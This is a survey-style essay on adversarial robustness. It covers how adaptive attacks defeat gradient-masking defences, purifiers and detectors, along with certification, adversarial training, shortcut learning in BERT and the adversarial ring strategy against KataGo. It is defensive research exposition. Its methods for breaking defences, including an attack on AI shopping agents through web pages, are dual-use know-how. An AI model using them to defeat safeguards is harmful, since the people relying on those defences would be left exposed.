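In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some included a step such as rounding, which has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, which made any single gradient misleading, or ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. By estimating the gradient in other ways, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defences that didn't mask the gradient were both forms of adversarial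 training.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, was a direct response to the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues. It tries to stop the network from responding linearly by replacing each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its developers reported 50 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 per pixel, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero. This failure is weak evidence against the linear account, because a network can add up the ones to recover the original brightness.

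Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. One is that random guessing finds errors where a gradient attack finds none. Other researchers began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned that the list doesn't cover every case and isn't a conclusive test.

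### Cleaning the input

Input purification is based on the idea that adversarial examples lie off the thin sheet of natural images. A generative model, trained to produce realistic images, moves the input back towards the sheet before classification.

Athalye and colleagues tested two early versions of this approach. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image close to the input. Its developers reported 46 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the new attack reduced this to 9 per cent. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the nearest image its generator can produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged. The real version altered them, and a second attack, aimed at that version, succeeded only 45 per cent of the time. An image can therefore fit a generative model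 of natural images and still fool a classifier, though a generator's outputs only approximate the set of natural images.

More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They typically add noise to the input, which is meant to mask the perturbation, and then reconstruct a clean image. Early results looked strong, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later tests that found less robustness. One re-evaluation put robust accuracy at 45.83 per cent, and another found 16.8 per cent after controlling for the purifier's randomness. A real attacker can't usually predict the random choices, so the lower figure may understate how well purifiers work in practice. But it suggests that much of the protection comes from randomness rather than from removing the perturbation.

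*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) supports this reading. It maps how purifiers respond to small changes and finds that they rarely restore an attacked image to the original, and more often weaken or redirect the perturbation. The paper also explains why some early tests of diffusion models were too weak. A common attack relies on the approximation that the purifier leaves the image almost unchanged, which is roughly true of blurring or compression but not of diffusion.

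Simple cleaning methods do badly once the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. Against an attacker who didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0 per cent with JPEG compression and 39.6 per cent with added noise. Against an attacker who took the defence into account, it fell to 8.3 and 12.1 per cent respectively. The test used only 60 pages, so the figures are imprecise, but the drop is large. This finding applies to these two simple methods, not to the diffusion purifiers in the same study.

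The proxy-feature explanation is compatible with purification working. Suppose an attacker in the artificial task shifts the 400 measurements but leaves the coarse cue alone. A purifier could replace the measurements with values that usually accompany the cue. This would remove the attack, but also the information the measurements added, so accuracy couldn't exceed the 90 per cent achievable from the cue alone. Similarly, a diffusion model might replace a faint dog pattern in a picture of a cat with a pattern typical of cats. The classifier would then depend on the purifier to identify what the picture shows, and the purifier is itself a network that someone can attack.

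### Detecting attacked images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and got past all of them, even though recognising that something is wrong with an input seems easier than labelling it correctly. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector is robust up to distance e, meaning that it accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within e of it. This detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to e/2:

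1. Run the detector on the possibly attacked image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within a distance of e/2 for any image that it accepts, and use that label.

The search can always find an image, because the clean original is within e/2 of the input. Any image it finds is within e of the original, so the detector must label that image correctly.

The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the proof doesn't rule out good detectors. But it gives reason to doubt some claims about them. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75 per cent against L2 changes of 2.9, which would imply a slow classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier known reached 30 per cent. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Tramèr thought the most likely reason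 was that most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which aren't adapted to the detector.

In the artificial task, a natural detector would reject any input where the cue and the sum of the measurements disagree. It would catch about 90 per cent of attacks on the measurements, but would also reject about 10 per cent of ordinary inputs, because the cue is sometimes wrong. A better detector could not separate these ordinary inputs from the attacked ones, because they look exactly alike.

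Recent detectors still do well against fixed attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds 51 simple image statistics, such as measures of edges and texture, to a small classifier, and reports reliable detection of several standard attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one attack and found that it also recognised others. Standard perturbations therefore leave traces, even if they contain real signal. These results don't show whether an attacker can avoid leaving traces, so studies such as *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) test detectors against both attackers who don't know about the detector and attackers who know everything about it.

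In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) aimed attacks of 8/255 directly at four standard detectors, which used the classifier's confidence or internal activity. On three datasets, 97 to 100 per cent of successful attacks got past the detectors. The attacked images usually scored as more normal than real ones.

Their own detector did better. It uses a verifier, which is a copy of the classifier trained on attacks designed to fool both networks, and rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. With the threshold set to reject about 5 per cent of ordinary images, between 51 and 57 per cent of the attacks still got through. Without the training on attacks, 99.8 per cent got through on CIFAR-10. The training also reduced the verifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 85.7 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for the original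 classifier. The improvement therefore came from a form of adversarial training, which probably changed the features the verifier used.

About 95 per cent of L2 attacks of length 3 succeeded on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38 per cent succeeded on STL-10, a third set of photographs. The size of the attacks may explain the difference. The attacks used in training changed each pixel by up to 8/255, which gives a length of at most 1.7 on the small CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, so the L2 attacks were much larger. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels at full size, where the same per-pixel change can reach a length of 5.2.

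### Certifying a prediction

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks, because it proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, has the model classify every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer can't change if the attacker's perturbation has an L2 length below

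R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies given the top label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share given any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". Allowing for sampling error, the true share is at least 90 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, so no other label can have more than 10 per cent. The corresponding positions on the normal curve are 1.28 and −1.28, which gives

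R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. In the worst case, the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards a flat boundary. A change of length 0.3 could then lower the share of "cat" answers from 90 to 75 per cent, and one of 0.64 could lower it to 50 per cent, where another label might win.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated distance would alter the prediction.

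| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at an L2 distance of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a distance of 1.0, and 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a distance of 3.0 |

These distances are small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 12, four times the largest distance in the table. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues used the same noise level for every image, a restriction that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to remove.

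The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds whether the model relies on ears, faint patterns or accidents of training. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the model uses sensible features. Cohen and colleagues note that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged. In the artificial task, a classifier that uses only the sum of the 400 measurements would be correctly certified against changes up to length 3 for a typical input. It would still rely entirely on faint patterns, and an attacker could fool it by shifting every measurement by 0.3, a change of length 6. A certified model can also misclassify a cow on a beach. The warning in the title of *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) applies here too.

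Smoothing is most useful against adversarial bugs. If an image falls into a small pocket of error that contains 1 per cent of its noisy copies, the other 99 per cent will determine the majority vote. The crops and rotations that Crawford and colleagues tried usually undid bugs, so noise may well do the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation also reduced bugs.

### Training with noise

Randomised smoothing usually works well only if the model has also trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares models trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10, using an L1 limit, which caps the total change to pixel values. At a limit of 0.5, three established methods had a certified accuracy of 10 to 13 per cent without noise in training, about the same as guessing, and 56 to 70 per cent with it. The paper's own method scored 84 to 86 per cent,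 but it approximates the model as linear near each image, which the proof by Cohen and colleagues doesn't need to do.

Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with noisy images. Cohen and colleagues point out that heavily noisy images look nothing like ordinary training images, so a standard network never learns to classify them. But noise also changes which features are worth learning. Ilyas and colleagues expected it to disrupt non-robust features most, making models less likely to use them.

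In the earlier example with two measurements, the classifier gave a weight of 1 to the first and 250 to the second, which hardly varied within a class. If training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best weights become about 0.8 and 0.4. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 then no longer changes a typical answer, but clean accuracy falls from almost 100 to about 85 per cent. Adversarial training has a similar effect in this example.

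Noise doesn't discourage every non-robust feature, though. The same noise mostly cancels out in the sum of the 400 measurements, so the sum alone would still be right 99.6 per cent of the time. Reversing a typical sum takes an L2 change of 3, while reversing the coarse cue takes just over 1, so the sum is even more robust by that measure. The sum is non-robust only when the attacker can change every measurement a little. Gaussian noise therefore favours features that withstand L2 attacks, which aren't always those that withstand attacks with a per-pixel limit.

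### Weak tests or real signal?

Most of the failures show only that researchers didn't test their defences hard enough. A defence that hides gradients would have failed whatever made the model vulnerable, and a detector tested only on fixed attacks could fail under either explanation. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that defences often look stronger than they are until someone designs an attack for them. It also shows that such attacks can be hard to build, so a defence that has survived so far may still fail against a better attack.

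Even a well-designed attack doesn't show what it exploited. Nakkiran found adversarial bugs for nearly every image at 8/255, so if a defence failed to remove them, an attack could break it without using any real features. Tramèr's proof also doesn't depend on the cause of the vulnerability.

The partial successes are more informative. The verifier needed training on attacks, and randomised smoothing needed training on noise. Both kinds of training can change the features a model uses and tend to reduce clean accuracy, as the proxy-feature explanation predicts. But training on attacks could also remove bugs, and heavy noise hides details that people use too, so neither result is decisive.

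Researchers could test whether attacks that get past a purifier or detector use real features or exploit bugs by repeating the relabelling experiment with those attacks. If a model trained on the relabelled attacks could classify ordinary images, the defence would have let real features through. If the model learned nothing useful, even from a large training set, the attacks would mostly have exploited bugs, and a better defence of the same kind might still work.

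## How well do defences that change what a model relies on work?

If an attack changes patterns that really do predict the label, a model that relies on them is working as trained, so engineers have to prevent that reliance during training. They can alter the training images so that the patterns no longer predict the label, as with robustified datasets, or alter the objective so that relying on the patterns raises the loss. Both methods require someone to decide first which changes to an image shouldn't affect the answer, because this can't be determined from the images alone.

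Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon, and they extend this view to methods for explaining a model's decisions. A method that tidies an explanation until it looks sensible may hide features that the model uses. Anyone who wants explanations that are both clear and accurate therefore has to change how they train the model.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the main defence of this kind. It looks for the parameters θ that achieve

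min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10:

1. Start from a random change to the image, within the limit of 8/255 per pixel.
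2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent, each moving every pixel by 2/255.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss, then attack the next images afresh, because the model has changed.

Their loss, known as TRADES, also takes the unaltered image into account, and one setting controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

In a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. As in the linear account, an attacker with a limit of e can use an input with weight w to lower the score by up to e × |w|. In the artificial task with one coarse cue and 400 faint measurements, each measurement averages 0.15 in the direction of the label. A weight of 1 on a measurement adds 0.15 to the score on average, but lets an attacker with a limit of 0.3 remove 0.3, so the best weight in training is zero. The cue keeps its weight because a weight of 1 on it adds 0.8, and the attacker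 can remove only 0.3.

Adversarial training works like a prior, an assumption the model starts with instead of learning from the data. The assumption is that the model should ignore any feature an attacker could reverse within the perturbation limit, however well that feature predicts the label.

A robust classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how far the attacker can shift each input. If the limit is 0.1, each measurement still helps on balance, so the best robust classifier uses all 400 along with the cue. It is 99.7 per cent accurate on clean inputs and 93 per cent accurate under attack. If the limit is 0.3, the best robust classifier can do no better than the cue's 90 per cent.

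The inner attack also requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, report savings of 8 to 25 per cent from training on ordinary images before introducing attacks, with similar or better robustness. If an ordinary step takes a ninth of the computation, saving 25 per cent means replacing a little over a quarter of the attacked steps with ordinary ones. The result suggests that ordinary training gives a model a useful starting point, even if many of the features it learns are fragile.

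### The best scores so far

Developers usually compare robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues say they generally accept only models that have usable gradients and classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. These rules exclude many defences that only make attacks harder to compute. The CIFAR-10 list also includes, for comparison, an ordinary network with 94.78 per cent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

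In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for attacks with a per-pixel limit was still a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. The leading entry for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was from 2023.

| Dataset and attacker's limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.68% | 73.71% |
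| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Some higher figures have turned out to be overestimates. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that adding an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained robust model's internal values raised robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56 to 62.12 per cent on ImageNet. But according to RobustBench, an attack that estimates the gradient through the operator reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the figure without it. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench likewise gives 42.25 per cent with the operator and 42.66 without. The apparent gain on these two datasets was therefore gradient masking, and the ImageNet gain is suspect for the same reason.

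### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without showing what an ordinary model would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary networks. The fairest comparison is with a network of the same design, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a related design for another 94.

| Dataset and attacker's limit | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Points lost, same or related design | Points lost, same design only |
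|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 |

Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary model on each dataset, which makes the losses look larger, at up to 29 points on CIFAR-100. That comparison mixes losses from robustness with the effects of different designs and training data. The averages in the table understate the losses in some cases, because many robust models had extra training images that the ordinary ones didn't. They also include models from as far back as 2018.

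Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy less than it used to. Croce and colleagues list several CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, WideResNet-28-10. The ordinary version has a clean accuracy of 94.78 per cent. A version from 2019, adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images, has a clean accuracy of 89.69 per cent and a robust accuracy of 59.53 per cent. One from 2023, trained with synthetic images from a diffusion model, has a clean accuracy of 92.44 per cent and a robust accuracy of 67.31 per cent.

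Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so part of the earlier loss of accuracy came from a shortage of training images. Ilyas and colleagues likewise expected robust training to need more images. On CIFAR-10, robust features seem to be nearly enough to match the accuracy of an ordinary network of this design. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 may mean that finer distinctions depend more on fragile features, or just that the training sets are still too small.

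Developers can also limit the loss of clean accuracy by combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one. MixedNUTS, which does this, has a clean accuracy of 95.19 per cent and a robust accuracy of 69.71 per cent on the same CIFAR-10 list.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models and more data would close the remaining gap. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results with the formula

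loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain however large they became. Since poor synthetic images limit what a model can learn, the researchers let B and E depend on image quality.

According to the formula, when the images are good, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much computing power should go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as many images. By this standard the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large. A network of 79 million parameters trained with the same computing power reached a robust accuracy of 71.59 per cent, compared with 70.69 per cent for the older network. The researchers then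 used more computing power to train the current leader.

They forecast that further scaling would raise robust accuracy to only about 90 per cent, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time. Their own record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

A forecast that extends a curve a billionfold can't be precise, and different formulas for the curve gave different values for the loss that would remain. The curve also describes only one training method, applied to one family of networks on one dataset. It gives good reason to doubt that this method will solve the problem, but a better method could follow a different curve.

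### How people classify the images that fool the model

To see why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the research team classified these images and then the unattacked originals. Their accuracy was about 64 per cent on the attacked images, roughly 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 test images perfectly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

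The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the class on their label. Some showed nothing recognisable, but in 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people asked gave the same wrong answer as the model. The attack had in effect turned the object into a different one, using changes of a size that researchers usually regard as too small to notice.

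The agreement between the two 90 per cent figures may be a coincidence. The three participants all worked on the project, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them, so the study didn't measure how robust people are. CIFAR-10 photographs are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and the participants misclassified more than a tenth of this difficult selection even before the attack.

People could still read 1,902 of the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, or nearly three-quarters. The rest are invalid images, which make a perfect score impossible, but removing them from the test raises the model's robust accuracy only from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

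### When a pixel limit replaces human judgement

The invalid images also expose a problem with the training objective. The limit of 8/255 per pixel is meant to allow only changes that people would consider irrelevant, and adversarial training keeps the original label for every image within that limit. If an attack turns a horse into a convincing deer, training still teaches the model to label the image "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training do produce invalid images.

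An attacker could hide a hairline fracture by editing an X-ray, within the limit, to show an intact bone. A model that gives the same answer everywhere within the limit must give the original and edited images the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. A standard robustness test around the original image would count this as a success, although the model has learned to ignore what a radiologist would find decisive.

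Researchers call this failure excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that it also affects ordinary networks. They could change the content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's internal activity. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found that defences can make the problem worse. They made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers chose but not the answers of robust models, including some models whose answers were certified to stay the same.

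A smaller limit would reduce excessive invariance, but it would also let the model keep more fragile features. No single limit suits every image, because the change needed to alter what people see varies between images. For example, a large, sharp object can remain visible after a change that would erase a hairline crack.

The opposite problem arises with changes that exceed the limit but that people easily ignore. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training helps on average across all the types of corruption in the collection the foggy images came from. Croce and colleagues point to an explanation based on spatial frequency, which measures how finely a pattern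 varies across an image. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog mainly disturbs.

The artificial task shows how large this effect can be. Suppose fog makes the coarse cue match the label only 60 per cent of the time but does not affect the 400 measurements. The ordinary classifier is still about 99.8 per cent accurate, because the measurements usually outweigh the cue. The robust classifier uses only the cue, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent. Removing the patterns that one kind of attack can reverse may leave a model more dependent on the remaining ones.

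### Teaching models the features people use

Developers can also try to teach a model what to use, rather than specify what it should ignore. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to use shape by repainting ImageNet photographs in random styles, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The network was also more robust to many kinds of image distortion. Training towards shape is a sensible response to a texture shortcut, but it does not guarantee protection against small perturbations, because a network can measure outlines, like texture, in a fragile way.

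Another approach uses records of which parts of an image people find informative. Linsley and colleagues had collected such records with an online game. In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2022), Fel and colleagues used these records and found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the parts of the image that most affected their answers matched people's choices less well. Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between a map of the pixels that most affect the network's answer and the map that people produced. Networks trained this way matched people better and classified images more accurately.

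A year later, Linsley and colleagues' *Adversarial Alignment* examined how harmonisation affects attacks. More accurate ordinary networks took larger perturbations to fool, but those perturbations overlapped less with the parts of an object that people use to recognise it. Attacks on harmonised networks had to be both large and concentrated on those parts. This would make it harder to fool the network without people noticing.

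These maps record where people look for evidence, though, and not what they find there. A network could attend only to a cat's face and still judge it by a fragile sum. Suppose the face fills 50 by 50 pixels, or 7,500 colour values, to which a linear classifier gives weights with an average size of 0.01. Changing each value by 8/255 can shift the score by

7,500 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 2.35,

enough to raise a logistic classifier's confidence from 50 to 91 per cent. Human maps would rule out attacks on the background, but developers would still need another constraint to stop this one.

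In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to copy a different aspect of human vision. Their network receives noisy versions of the same image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. They reported robust accuracy close to the best on RobustBench without adversarial training. Perturbations made against the network also looked like the target class, as expected if it used features that people recognise.

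A re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradient. Most of the claimed robustness disappeared under attacks adapted to the defence. Perturbations that people can recognise are therefore poor evidence that a model is robust, because a different attack may find less meaningful changes that work just as well.

More recent work has looked at how a network turns its features into an answer. The final layer of an ordinary ResNet-34 adds up weighted features. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced this layer with a rule that picks the class whose centre is nearest to the input's features. Under very small attacks, this version stayed highly accurate while the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed. Wang attributes the difference to the distance rule being less sensitive to changes in the features.

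The rule can't be the whole explanation. Subtracting the squared distances to two class centres gives a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so both versions separate any two classes with a linear boundary in feature space. Either training with the distance rule changed what the network learned, or the attack was worse at finding the network's errors. Wang's full method is an add-on for adversarially trained models, and it can also mask gradients. Wang tests the second possibility for this method with attacks computed on substitute models.

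Salvatore and colleagues suggest another target, arguing that a robust network must accept a much smaller variety of images as examples of each class. None of the 18 networks they measured was trained with that explicit aim, so whether it would work as a training objective is still unknown.

### Choosing a defence for a particular model

An engineer whose model fails on altered images can narrow down the cause before starting adversarial training. The engineer can first run the attacked images through retrained copies of the model, as Crawford and colleagues did, to separate quirks of one model from features that all the copies learned. At least one copy should have a different architecture and separate training data.

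If 200 attacks succeed and the copies resist 50 of them, removing every quirk would prevent at most a quarter of these failures. It would probably prevent fewer, because an attacker who can no longer use a quirk may change a feature instead. The engineer should run the test at the attack size the model is likely to face, because the share of quirks that Crawford and colleagues counted fell as the limit on attack size grew.

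If the attacks make only small changes to each pixel, retrained copies won't reveal a visible shortcut, such as a model treating grass as evidence for a cow. A second test pastes part of one image into another. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated this in 2022 in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method searches a collection of natural images for patches that make a network misclassify the pictures they are pasted into. People can recognise the patches, so they can often describe the false association.

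For the cow detector, an engineer might paste patches of grass into photographs of empty beaches and, as a control, paste equally large patches of pebbles in the same places. If grass raises the "cow" score much more than pebbles do, the model is using grass as evidence. Without the control, the engineer couldn't tell whether the model was responding to the grass or to the editing in general.

People should also classify a sample of the attacked images. The results of all these checks point towards different responses.

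| Result | Likely cause | First response to try | Support for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copies resist the attack | A quirk of one model | Sharpness-aware minimisation or randomised smoothing | Sharpness-aware minimisation removed some quirks on small images; using smoothing for this purpose is an inference |
| The copies respond, but people see no change | A non-robust feature | Adversarial training, with a limit that people have checked | Well established for attacks within the limit, with a cost in clean accuracy |
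| A pasted patch changes the answer | A visible shortcut | New or altered training images in which the patch no longer predicts the class | Established for texture; an inference for other shortcuts |
| People change their answer too | An invalid image | A smaller limit, or a new label | An inference, supported by one small human study |

Evidence supports both tests, but the order in which to run them is a practical judgement. Retraining a few copies takes much less compute than adversarially training a large model, so it makes sense to do it first. Choosing a defence based on a test result is less certain, particularly outside the small image datasets on which researchers have compared copies.

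After adversarial training, engineers should repeat the paste test and also check the model on foggy images, blurred images and images from new places. A model that no longer relies on faint patterns may rely more on grass than it did before.

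## Does the explanation hold beyond image classifiers?

Nearly all the evidence for the proxy-feature explanation comes from photographs. Even CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, takes an image that an attacker can alter without anyone noticing. In sentences and board games like Go, people can see when a word or a stone has changed, so the nearest equivalent of a small perturbation is a change that shouldn't affect the right answer.

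Models in other fields may well also learn patterns their designers didn't intend. Establishing whether attacks on them work by adding real evidence for the wrong answer is harder. It would take something like the relabelling experiment, which trains a new model on attacked inputs labelled with the attack's target.

### Word overlap in place of meaning

The sentence "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", although both contain the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that language models got such pairs wrong. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, and one shortcut could be to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second.

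In MNLI, a standard training collection for this task, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it, so it gave the right answer for 89 per cent of these examples. The counterexamples may not have taught the models much, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contained a negation such as "not". A model could get those right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in only the first sentence means the sentences contradict each other.

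McCoy and colleagues used templates to write 30,000 test pairs, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. They tested four models, including BERT, one of the best language models at the time. All four did well on ordinary MNLI questions. On the new pairs, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in the nurse example, BERT got every pair wrong. Other research had found that BERT could handle grammar that depends on telling subject from object, so it probably had the information and didn't use it.

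Adding examples like the test pairs to the training data reduced the problem, as the proxy-feature explanation predicts.

However, the error is the reverse of the one in an image attack. Swapping the nurse and the pilot changes the right answer but not the model's answer. This is excessive invariance, which adversarial training can make worse in image models. Word overlap is also a visible proxy, more like the grass behind a cow than a faint pattern of pixels. The study therefore shows that language models can learn shortcuts, but provides little evidence about why tiny changes fool image classifiers. Its error rates come from models trained for one task in 2019 and can't be applied to current language models.

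To run a relabelling experiment on text, an experimenter would give each pair of sentences a random label, reword the pair without changing its meaning until a model chose that label, and train a new model on the reworded pairs. If the new model did well on ordinary pairs, the rewordings must have contained real evidence, such as words that often appear in contradictions. McCoy and colleagues didn't try this because they wanted to know which rule the models followed. The difficult part would be keeping the meaning fixed, since even slight shifts towards the new labels could teach the model the intended rule, much as robust features leaked into the image experiment.

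### A Go program that misjudges rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits" per move. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights.

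Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

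An earlier adversary exploited a simpler fault by tricking KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before. A bug should be removable in this way, with almost no loss of strength. The weakness with rings has been much harder to remove.

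### What the program may have learned instead of liberties

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself was the problem by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The edits changed the true score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few of the 256 channels in one late layer. It disappeared in a control where the ring was already broken in both positions.

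David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion of the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. It could count a group's liberties by moving a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, but in a ring the total can come round again and count the same liberties twice, so a group with four liberties might look safe because it seems to have eight.

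To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to push the network toward this more complicated method. He was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea but had not confirmed it directly.

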